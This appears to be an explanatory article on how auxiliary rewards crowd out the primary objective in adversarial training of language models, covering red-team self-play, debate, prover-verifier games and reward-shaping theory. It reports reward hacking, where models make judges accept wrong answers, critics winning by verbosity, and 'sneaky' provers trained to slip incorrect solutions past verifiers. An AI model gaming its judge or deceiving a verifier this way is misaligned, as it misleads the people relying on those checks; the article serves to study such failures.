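# When auxiliary rewards crowd out the primary objective in adversarial training

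## Adversarial training and the rewards it uses

Adversarial training is a family of methods for improving a machine-learning model by making it face an opponent. The opponent, which may be a second model or another copy of the same one, is meant to produce the inputs, objections or false answers that the first model handles worst. Researchers first used it on small image classifiers. With language models, it now often takes the form of a game in which two or more players produce text, the result is scored, and a learning algorithm adjusts the players to score better next time.

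The score is a proxy for the primary objective, which is the purpose of the training, such as finding real failures of a model or getting a judge to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Designers usually add auxiliary rewards, which are extra rewards or penalties for qualities such as variety, brevity, format and clear style, hoping to support the primary objective. Sometimes these auxiliary rewards crowd out the primary objective, meaning that the model comes to earn its reward from them and does worse on the primary objective than it would have without them.

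### Reinforcement learning for a language model

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that raise its score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random. It earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many attempts it settles on a rule that earns more points. The rule for choosing actions is called the policy, and the points are the reward.

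For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In each training step, the model samples one or more outputs for a prompt, a grader gives each output a reward, and the algorithm updates the model's weights to make better outputs more probable and worse ones less so. In many current methods, an output counts as better if its reward is above the average for the same prompt. The difference between its reward and that average is called its advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update.

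As Lambert explains, one prompt and one complete answer usually make up the whole episode, and the answer receives a single number. A long solution that goes wrong in its last line can therefore earn the same zero as one that was nonsense from the start. Lambert also describes the usual brake on this process, a penalty for drifting away from the model that training began with. The algorithm then maximises

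E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward, E[r] its average over sampled outputs, π the current policy and π_ref the starting model. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards that come from models trained on human or AI preferences, from rules that a program can check (such as whether the final answer matches the reference), and from language models that grade the output directly. In a game between models, the judge or verifier is the model or person whose verdict decides the reward.

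### An attacker against a defender

Red teaming means probing a system for failures as an adversary would. In automated red teaming, a model writes the attacks. Some are jailbreaks, which try to get the target to produce content that its rules forbid. Others are prompt injections, which insert instructions that conflict with what the user or developer asked for. These instructions might appear in a web page that the target reads while working on a task.

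Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a fairly pure version of the game between attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless seed prompt. It rewrites harmful seeds to be stealthier and harmless ones to look dangerous while staying harmless. The defender answers the rewritten prompt. A separate classifier then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the opposite. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win by refusing everything.

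The game is zero-sum, meaning the attacker's payoff is the defender's with the sign reversed. This structure is appealing in theory because, as Liu and colleagues prove, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. To see why, suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer, worth −1, to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the best attacker would hold the defender to −1. A defender that refuses everything never scores below zero, so the defender could gain by switching to refusal, and the original pair was not in equilibrium. The theorem does not show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" here means rated safe by the judge.

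Liu and colleagues' attacker and defender are also the same network. In self-play with shared weights, one model takes both roles under different instructions, and updates from both roles change the same weights. The opponent then improves along with the player, and the designers need to train only one model.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, dispute both choices. They argue that sharing weights entangles the two roles and can produce degenerate outcomes, such as an attacker that refuses to write attacks. They also argue that strict zero-sum scoring makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good way to deflect a harmful request. They instead train two separate models and reward the attacker only for getting the defender to comply with a harmful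 request or deflect a harmless one.

An attacker can train against a defender that does not learn. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers against a fixed defender, GPT-4 Turbo, to collect many different failures. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an OpenAI attacker that trains against a population of learning defenders, and that the company used in the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. The payoffs in that setup are typically asymmetric, with the attacker rewarded for eliciting a valid failure and a defender rewarded for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

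### A generator and a critic before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the players compete before a judge who may be less capable than they are. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw in an argument once an opponent points it out, even if the judge could not have found it unaided.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a game at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A generator, "Alice", writes a solution. A critic, "Bob", reads the problem and the solution and writes a critique. The judge, a smaller language model with frozen weights, reads all three and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are again one model in two roles, and each reasons in a section hidden from the opponent and the judge. In a longer variant, Alice also writes a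 rebuttal.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. Alice receives the fraction of votes she wins, r, and Bob receives 1 − r, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25. The two payoffs add up to one, which makes the game constant-sum. Its equilibria are those of a zero-sum game, because shifting a payoff by a constant does not change which strategy is best. During debate training, the payoff from the contest depended entirely on persuading the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

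### Helpful and sneaky provers before a verifier

Prover-verifier games, like debate, use a judge weaker than the model it judges, but they also train the judge, and the reward depends on whether answers are correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. One model, the prover, plays two roles under different instructions. The helpful prover is meant to write correct solutions that convince the judge, called the verifier, and the sneaky prover is meant to write incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It sees one solution at a time, without objections from an opponent.

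Each round first trains a verifier on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, then trains the provers against that verifier. The theoretical reward must meet two conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) must always earn more than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more. Kirchner and colleagues aim for two properties from the theory of interactive proofs: completeness, meaning that the helpful prover produces correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution past the verifier.

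The helpful prover and the verifier both gain when the verifier accepts a correct solution, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum. Only the sneaky prover works against the verifier. A recent variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), keeps the three parts but has a separate solver find the answer instead of the prover, and a "translator" write the convincing proof.

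### Why designers add further rewards

A reward given only for winning is often too rare to learn from. An untrained attacker may fail almost every time, and if every output in a batch fails, each reward equals the batch average, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives the update no direction. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded scale instead. An output earns a low reward if a program cannot extract an attack from it, a slightly higher one if the attack is well-formed but fails, and a high one if the attack is well-formed and succeeds.

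Noisy judgements are another difficulty. Kenton and colleagues average eight votes because a single verdict from a language model is unreliable, and Paulus and colleagues have their judge compare two responses because, they argue, such models are poor at giving absolute scores. These fixes add no new reward, but they don't remove errors that the judge makes consistently, and a policy will learn to exploit those errors if doing so raises its reward. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may succeed by exploiting the grader rather than the defender. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange because the judge favoured length.

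Even when a model earns its reward legitimately, the result may be of little use. Reinforcement learning tends to find one attack that works and repeat it with small changes, which Beutel and colleagues give as the reason for their diversity rewards. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, saw the same narrowing in attackers rewarded only for success, even as their success kept rising. A defender trained on such attacks learns to block only one kind. A different problem appeared in mathematics, where Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and the solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

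The table gives the usual additions, with one example of each.

| Auxiliary reward | Recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Attacker | Beutel and colleagues pay more for an attack the less it resembles the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal. |
| Style | Attacker | Beutel and colleagues also measure that resemblance after removing the part of the text's numerical representation that reflects its topic, so that a change of tactics is what pays. |
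| Length | Critic | Kenton and colleagues subtract a penalty in proportion to the words over a limit of 50, 100 or 150. |
| Format | Both players | Liu and colleagues pay a bonus if a program can separate the private reasoning from the answer, and charge the same amount if it cannot. |
| Faithfulness | Attacker | Liu and colleagues pay a bonus when a rewritten prompt stays harmful or harmless like its seed. |
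| Clarity | Helpful prover | Kirchner and colleagues combine a check of the answer with a small verifier's score for the solution. |
| Helpfulness | Defender | Wallace and colleagues reward finishing the user's original task as well as resisting the attack. |

Yang and colleagues add an auxiliary reward for progress at each step of a long solution, a kind more common outside adversarial games. Whether a reward counts as auxiliary depends on the goal. The verifier's score is an extra if the goal is only correct answers, but it is close to the main objective if people must also be able to check them. The same is true of helpfulness, which Liu and colleagues build into the game itself through the payoff for refusals.

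Designers also differ in how they combine auxiliary rewards with the primary one. Liu and colleagues add them to the game reward. Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards together, so an attack cannot score well if it neglects any one of them. Kenton and colleagues subtract a length penalty, but replace the player's whole reward with −1 if its reasoning section is badly formatted. In every case, the learning algorithm receives one number per output, which doesn't separate the primary objective from the auxiliary rewards.

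In classical theory, auxiliary rewards should do little harm, because reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, is supposed to leave the best behaviour roughly unchanged. Liu and colleagues defend their format and faithfulness terms similarly. Their safety theorem covers only the zero-sum part of the reward, so they treat the other terms as soft versions of rules that every player must obey, and argue that with heavy enough penalties the result stays close to that of the game with strict rules. This is plausible for a format, which a model can learn once and then satisfy every time. It is less obviously right for diversity or persuasive clarity, where a model can nearly always increase its reward a little more. Yang and colleagues note that each added term also gives the policy something new to exploit. The question is when a reward added to support the primary objective starts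 to determine what the model learns.

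## What crowding out is and how to recognise it

To test whether an auxiliary reward has crowded out the primary objective, a researcher trains two copies of the same model with the same prompts and amount of compute, but includes the auxiliary reward for only one. The researcher then scores both models on the primary objective, using prompts and a grader that were not used in training.

Behind this lies a distinction that Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, draw between two objectives. The inner objective is the reward that the algorithm maximises, α(r + f), where r is the original reward, f a weighted sum of added rewards and penalties, and α a scaling factor. The outer objective is the task itself, such as how far a simulated robot walks. The learning algorithm never sees it, and the designers use it only to score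 finished policies. Let G be the outer score, π₀ the policy that results from the primary reward alone, and π₁ the policy that results when the auxiliary reward is added. Crowding out requires, at equal compute,

G(π₁) < G(π₀)

Crowding out requires the inequality to hold and the policy's gains in reward to come from the auxiliary term. The inequality alone is not enough, because an added reward can also do harm in other ways, such as by making training unstable.

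*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of crowding out. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text, and gave them a small bonus whenever their predictions of what they would see next became more accurate. The bonus could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with a reward of 10 for completing the task. The agents still ended up completing almost no tasks, although their predictions were almost perfect. In three runs with bonuses of different sizes, the final success rate was 1% or lower. Training with the same algorithm but no bonus never collapsed.

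Most comparisons are less clear. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write long research reports, tested its citation reward by splitting one run into two at step 650 and continuing both to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without, under otherwise identical settings. The average over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, though the run with the reward did better on one of the four. A gap of 0.6 points between two single runs is weak evidence of harm. It suggests that the reward had little effect after step 650, but the comparison doesn't show what the reward did before then.

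Whether an auxiliary reward helps or hurts can also depend on when the runs are compared. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) compared four rewards for agents performing a computer-security task, starting each run from the same model. At the best checkpoint, adding a bonus based on the number of rounds raised held-out success from 88% to 90%. At step 1,000, success was 75% with the bonus and 83% without it. Each checkpoint had only 100 held-out test runs, so chance could explain one eight-point gap, but the same bonus also lowered success by eight points when added to a different reward. A team that can pick the best checkpoint might keep the bonus, but a team without a reliable held-out score has more reason to drop it because it cannot tell when to stop training.

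A run without the auxiliary reward is useful even when the training curves already suggest crowding out. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on a five-part reward: overlap with the correct answer, a bonus for grounding the answer in retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while held-out exact-match accuracy had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. This looks like crowding out, but when Verma removed all four auxiliary terms, the agent collapsed by about step 600 and sent the search tool many useless queries. The auxiliary rewards as a group were therefore not clearly worse than having none. One may have displaced correctness while another prevented the collapse. Verma's attempts to remove the terms one at a time left this unresolved, because one run ran out of memory, another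 stopped early and a third had not begun.

### Reward hacking without an auxiliary reward

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in it, while the thing it was meant to measure stalls or falls. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) showed, using a "hidden-anchor audit", that this can happen with only one reward.

In the main experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each grade-school mathematics question four times, then judged its own answers without seeing a reference solution. Training made the answers it accepted more probable relative to those it rejected. Zhou kept the correct answers out of all prompts and training as the hidden anchor, so comparing the model's final answers with them gave an independent measure of accuracy. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94,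 averaged over three repeats, while true accuracy had stayed at about 0.20.

To check that the judge was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data but rewarded only exact matches to the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's pass rate did not inflate. The original run had no style bonus or length penalty to remove, so the problem came entirely from the signal used to represent correctness.

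The size of the gap needs some care. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am

which can never exceed 1 − a. A model that is right 20% of the time leaves room for a gap of 0.80, and Zhou's model filled 0.74 of it. Zhou had created that room deliberately, by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, on a related set of questions, it began with an accuracy of 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. A rerun with a Gemma model produced clear inflation in three of five repeats. The audit establishes that this kind of hacking happens, and that weak models on hard tasks are the most exposed, but the headline gap is no guide to its usual size.

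A language model that took no part in training is not necessarily a safe held-out grader, because the trained model's wrong answers can become more convincing in general. Zhou showed the same model's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after the first round, while a larger Qwen judge went from 57% to 77%. Judges did much better when they had to write down their own answer before using the one they were given. On a smaller set of questions, the original judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute, but about 1% when it had to write its own answer first. This method needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can match.

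In reward hacking, the primary reward rises but true performance does not. In crowding out, the primary reward tends to stall or fall while the auxiliary reward rises. Both can happen at once. For example, a bonus for confident prose might push a model towards answers that its judge wrongly accepts, so both rewards would rise while accuracy fell. Only a run without the bonus could then show how much of the drop in accuracy the bonus caused.

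### Accepted trades and uneven games

Some auxiliary rewards promote a property that people want for its own sake. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for keeping to one language, which its developers tested by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores comparable, but coding scores fell slightly. The developers accepted this loss because people prefer text they can read.

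On the coding score alone, this would satisfy the inequality for crowding out. But it is a trade, because the developers also wanted readability and knew how much it would lower the coding score. The legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses in learning to be easy to check, can also be a trade if people have to check the answers. Almost any loss can be called a trade after the fact. A team can guard against this by writing down before training how much of the primary score it would give up for the auxiliary property, and treating a larger loss as a failure.

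In an uneven game, by contrast, one player overpowers the other. If the critic wins nearly every debate, the generator gets almost the same low reward whatever it writes, so it has little to learn from. This can happen even when the contest is the only source of reward, so removing an auxiliary term would not necessarily help. The remedy has to change the balance between the players, for instance by slowing or restricting the stronger one.

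A steady win rate can mean that both players are improving at the same pace or that neither is improving, so it does not prove that a game is balanced. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched generators and critics from slightly different points in training. Later generators did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed generator until about 25%. Beyond those points, neither improved consistently. The same test can reveal a lopsided game, in which one player's later versions keep winning more often while the other player's do not.

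### Cases where the definition is hard to apply

A diversity bonus for a red-team attacker can be crowding out or good design, depending on the primary objective. Suppose one attacker succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts but finds only three different failures, while another trained with the bonus succeeds in 60 and finds 20. The bonus has done harm if the objective is the attack success rate, but it has helped a great deal if the objective is to find as many different real failures as possible. The count of different failures must include only successful attacks, because an attacker can also earn the bonus by varying attacks that do not work. The count should also use a different measure of similarity from the one in the reward, since the attacker may simply have learned what the reward's measure treats as new.

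Crowding out is harder to recognise when the auxiliary reward is for convincingness, which is useful in correct answers but harmful in wrong ones. A rise in the verifier's average score in a prover-verifier game could therefore be good or bad, so researchers have to track its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge's acceptance rate before training was 31 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. After one round the gap had fallen to six points, even though the overall pass rate had risen. Such a narrowing of the gap is reward hacking if the judge's verdict was the whole reward. It may be crowding out if the designers added a score for persuasiveness to an existing reward for correctness. Researchers can test this with a run that leaves out the persuasiveness score.

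The word limit in debate adds an auxiliary penalty that can serve the primary objective even though it can weaken individual critiques. Kenton and colleagues concede that it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth, even when a longer explanation might help the judge. But without the limit, the critic won almost every exchange by being verbose, and if the judge nearly always sides with the critic, its verdicts are little help in telling which solutions are correct. The limit should therefore be evaluated by comparing the generator's accuracy and the judge's reliability across whole training runs. It also matters that the penalty applies only above the limit. With a limit of 100 words, a critic gains nothing by cutting 90 words to 40, whereas a penalty on every word would keep rewarding shorter critiques, down to empty ones.

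### What to record during training

Total reward doesn't reveal crowding out, because training can raise it by increasing either the primary or the auxiliary reward. Suppose an attacker's reward is its success rate plus half its style score. If its success rate falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while its style score rises from 0.20 to 0.60, total reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60, even though the attacker succeeds a quarter less often.

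Plotting each reward separately exposes crowding out with almost no extra work. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the reward curve combines the judge's verdict with penalties for length and format, so it could rise simply because the players had learned the rules. They also plot accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when the reward in a chart-reading task depended only on format, it grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Rewards that took the answer into account raised accuracy more than four times as much per unit of reward.

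A reward with a tiny average can still steer the update if it accounts for most of the differences between outputs in the same group, because advantages are relative. Wang's training runs recorded only batch averages, so there is no direct measure of how much of this variation came from the prediction reward. It is therefore useful to log each reward's spread within a group as well as its mean. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) describes an older method that goes further. The agent learns a separate estimate of future reward for each component, and the method uses these estimates to measure how strongly each component influences the agent's decisions.

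The held-out primary score needs to be measured on enough examples to detect crowding out. Verma at first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset. With so few questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points either way, which could hide serious crowding out or make it appear when there is none. One score of 66.7% fell to 55.6% when measured on 500 questions.

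These curves can suggest crowding out, but attributing the loss to a particular reward requires removing that reward and training again. Splitting a run from a shared checkpoint, as *DR Tulu* did, takes less compute than starting over, but it tests only the later part of training. Removing rewards one at a time can also miss a pair that does harm only in combination. Testing every combination of even four auxiliary rewards would take 16 runs, before any repeats to measure chance variation.

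### The economic precedent

Economists described a similar problem long before language models. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI, using "effort" only to describe the AI's behaviour. They note that developers can often inspect a reward model and calculate which qualities it overvalues. The analogy is weakest on the remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best, because their worker will do some work without a bonus and can follow instructions about how to divide it. By contrast,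 a policy that receives the same reward for every output learns nothing from that reward.

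## How an added bonus changes which behaviour is best

Crowding out can start with how the rewards add up, before training begins. An algorithm that maximises a sum of rewards favours the policy with the highest total, which may not be the policy that does best on the primary reward.

Suppose a red-team attacker could settle on any of three policies. Success, the primary objective, is the share of its attacks that work, and style is an average score between 0 and 1. The last four columns of this constructed example give the reward under different ways of combining success and style.

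| Policy | Success | Style | Success + 0.5 × style | Success + style | Success × style | Success × (0.5 + 0.5 × style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.70** | 0.80 | 0.12 | **0.36** |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | **1.00** | 0.09 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | **0.15** | 0.225 |

### Weighted sums

If the reward is success plus λ times style, policy A earns 0.6 + 0.2λ and policy B earns 0.1 + 0.9λ. These are equal when 0.5 = 0.7λ, so B overtakes A at λ = 5/7, or about 0.71. As λ passes this value, the best policy's success rate drops from 0.6 to 0.1. The total reward does not show this drop, because both policies earn about 0.74 when λ = 5/7.

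C is never the best policy, because it beats B only when λ is below 0.5 and beats A only when λ is above 1. An attacker who used A on four prompts out of seven and B on the other three would match C's style score of 0.5 and succeed 39% of the time instead of 30%. This mixture's weighted score is an average of A's and B's, so at any weight at least one of them scores higher than C. A designer who raises the weight slowly to find a compromise may therefore see the best policy jump straight from A to B.

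A small weight λ on the style bonus limits the loss in success. A policy with a lower success rate can earn a higher combined reward only if λ times its gain in style is larger than its loss in success. Style can rise by at most 1, so success can fall by at most λ. With λ = 0.1, the best policy under the combined reward is at most ten percentage points less successful than the most successful policy available.

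Wang's household agents collapsed even though their prediction bonus was at most a hundredth of the reward for completing a task. By the limit above, the best policy under the combined reward would complete tasks at a rate within one percentage point of the highest possible. The bonus therefore cannot have caused the collapse by changing which policy was best, so the cause must be how the bonus affected training.

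The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model makes the switch from A to B more gradual. With that penalty, the best policy no longer puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward. It gives each output y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose A and B are now two individual attacks with the scores in the table, the starting model is equally likely to produce either, and β is 0.1. Without a style reward, the best policy uses B less than 1% of the time. At λ = 0.5, it uses B about 18% of the time, and average success falls from 0.60 to 0.51. A weight well below the crossing point can therefore still cost something.

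The effect of the weight depends on the scales of the two scores. If a grader marks style out of ten instead of one, a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 1 did before. Many algorithms also rescale rewards during training, which can change the balance between the two scores.

### Products

Beutel and colleagues multiply their attackers' scores instead of adding them, so an attack that fails outright earns nothing. Under a sum, it would still earn its style reward. But in the example, multiplying favours C, which succeeds only half as often as A.

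When the success rate and style score are multiplied, the ranking of policies depends on the ratios between their scores. Moving from A to C halves the success rate but multiplies the style score by 2.5, so the product rises by a quarter. Large ratios are easy to achieve when a score starts near zero. For example, raising style from 0.02 to 0.04 increases the product as much as doubling the success rate. Changing the units of the style score doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every policy's reward by the same number. Adding a constant to the style score can change the ranking, and designers can use this to protect the primary objective.

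Suppose the style factor runs from 0.5 to 1, as in the last column of the table. Moving from A to C now raises the factor only from 0.6 to 0.75, which does not make up for halving the success rate, and A wins again. More generally, if the factor runs from a floor c up to 1, the best policy keeps at least a fraction c of the highest success rate available, because perfect style can raise the reward by a factor of at most 1/c. (The table multiplies averages, which assumes that style and success are unrelated from one attack to the next. The guarantee from the floor does not need that assumption.)

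*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward of this form for reasoning models:

r = r_v · (1 − α + α · q)

Here r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and α sets how much quality matters. A correct answer earns at least 1 − α, so a wrong answer with good reasoning can never earn more than a correct one with poor reasoning. But a policy that is unsure of the answer can earn more by giving up some accuracy for higher reasoning scores. With α = 0.5, a policy that is correct 40% of the time with perfect reasoning scores earns 0.40 on average, while one that is correct 60% of the time with the lowest scores earns 0.30.

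### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement-learning researchers had the same problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They report that the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). It earned the bonus on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

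Klassen's lecture slides illustrate the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each step along the row gives a reward of −1, and the final move to the goal gives 100. An agent at the first position does best by going straight to the goal, for a total of 97. Suppose it also receives a bonus of 3 for each step forward along the row. The direct route now earns 106, but a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses only 1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If later rewards are not discounted, repeating this forever earns more than any route that reaches the goal.

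The remedy is to subtract as much reward for a step back as the bonus adds for a step forward. Klassen gives the four positions values of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a value of 9. A step forward then adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. Going forward and back gives the agent a total reward of −2, as it did before the designers added the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general method. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the designer adds

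F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

Most of the added terms cancel along a path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T, their discounted total is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the potential of every state in between enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent receives this amount whatever it does, so every policy's expected total from that starting state shifts equally. The ranking of the policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same.

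Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, any other change may make a worse policy optimal, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task.

As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, later work required the potential to be zero in final states for tasks that end, and a potential learned from data will not automatically meet this requirement. The goal in Klassen's example has a potential of 9, which does no harm because the agent can finish in only one place. But suppose an attack could end in either a crude failure with a potential of 0 or an elegant failure with a potential of 1. The total would then include an extra reward for the elegant failure, and nothing later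 would cancel it.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by drawing exploration away from useful states. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that, for several algorithms that estimate the future reward of each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting those estimates at the potential. For these algorithms, shaping therefore helps only if the potential is a good initial guess. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective, even though the constant doesn't change the ranking of policies.

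In practice, people rarely use the method. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) observes that most applications rely on hand-designed rewards that may change the best policy. The paper's approach uses hints about which states are valuable to scale an exploration bonus. This bonus shrinks as the agent repeats an action in the same state, so the hints can guide the early search, for example by steering the agent away from the half of a maze without the goal, and lose influence later.

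Giving a bonus only once prevents circling, but it can still change which path is best, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes. For instance, an agent might detour past an extra milestone. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) adds another safeguard. Its agent follows instructions such as putting one object next to another, and receives a bonus for each relevant subtask, at most once per episode. If the agent completes the whole task, the algorithm subtracts the bonuses, adjusted for delay, so the episode's total reward is the same as it would be without them. Failed episodes keep their bonuses, so the bonuses must be small enough that collecting all of them and failing is worth less than succeeding.

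### When a whole text is one action

The theorem offers little help in the usual training of language models, where one prompt and one complete answer make up the episode. There are only two states, the prompt x and the end. If the end has zero potential, the shaping term is

F = γ · 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x)

which is the same for every answer to that prompt. It leaves the best answer unchanged, as the theorem promises, but it does not speed up learning either. Because the constant shifts the prompt's average reward as well, every advantage stays the same.

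If the finished text y has its own potential, the shaping term becomes γΦ(x, y) − Φ(x). This distinguishes between answers only because it contains an ordinary bonus for the finished text. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* uses such a term in its derivation. It presents the score for reasoning quality as potential-based shaping, but sets the potential to zero for the prompt alone instead of for the end. When the algorithm treats each response as a unit, the shaping terms add up to the quality score of the finished response. The floor under the product, not the classical cancellation, therefore protects correctness here, with the limits described above.

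*HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on training the software that controls a language model's steps, proves that a bonus for particular actions can change the best policy. Its experiments instead reward only the quality of the final result. A style bonus for a whole text is a bonus for a particular action, because the text is the action.

Potential-based shaping has more effect when each token counts as an action and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a potential built from a token-level model of output length. The resulting terms spread information that would otherwise arrive at the end across individual token choices, without rewarding short outputs as such. This could help an algorithm that assigns credit to tokens separately. If the algorithm instead sums the terms and gives every token in the answer the same advantage, they cancel as before.

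The scoring model that supplies this potential may itself be learning during adversarial training. *Length Value Model* recommends keeping the potential fixed while the policy trains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead relies on a 2012 theorem that allows the potential to change. Under the conditions Bahrpeyma sets out, the value that the algorithm adds when the agent enters a state must match the value it subtracts when the agent leaves, so recomputing only one of them with a newer scoring model breaks the cancellation. If the potential depends on the learner's own weights, the guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes the learner's state, and does not carry over to the original task.

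Even a perfect potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it cannot serve the purpose of many auxiliary rewards. Designers penalise long critiques and reward varied attacks because they want policies that produce short critiques or varied attacks to rank higher. They therefore have to accept some change in which behaviour is best and limit its size through the weight, a floor, or the stricter methods of constraints and priority rules.

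### Bonuses in a game against an opponent

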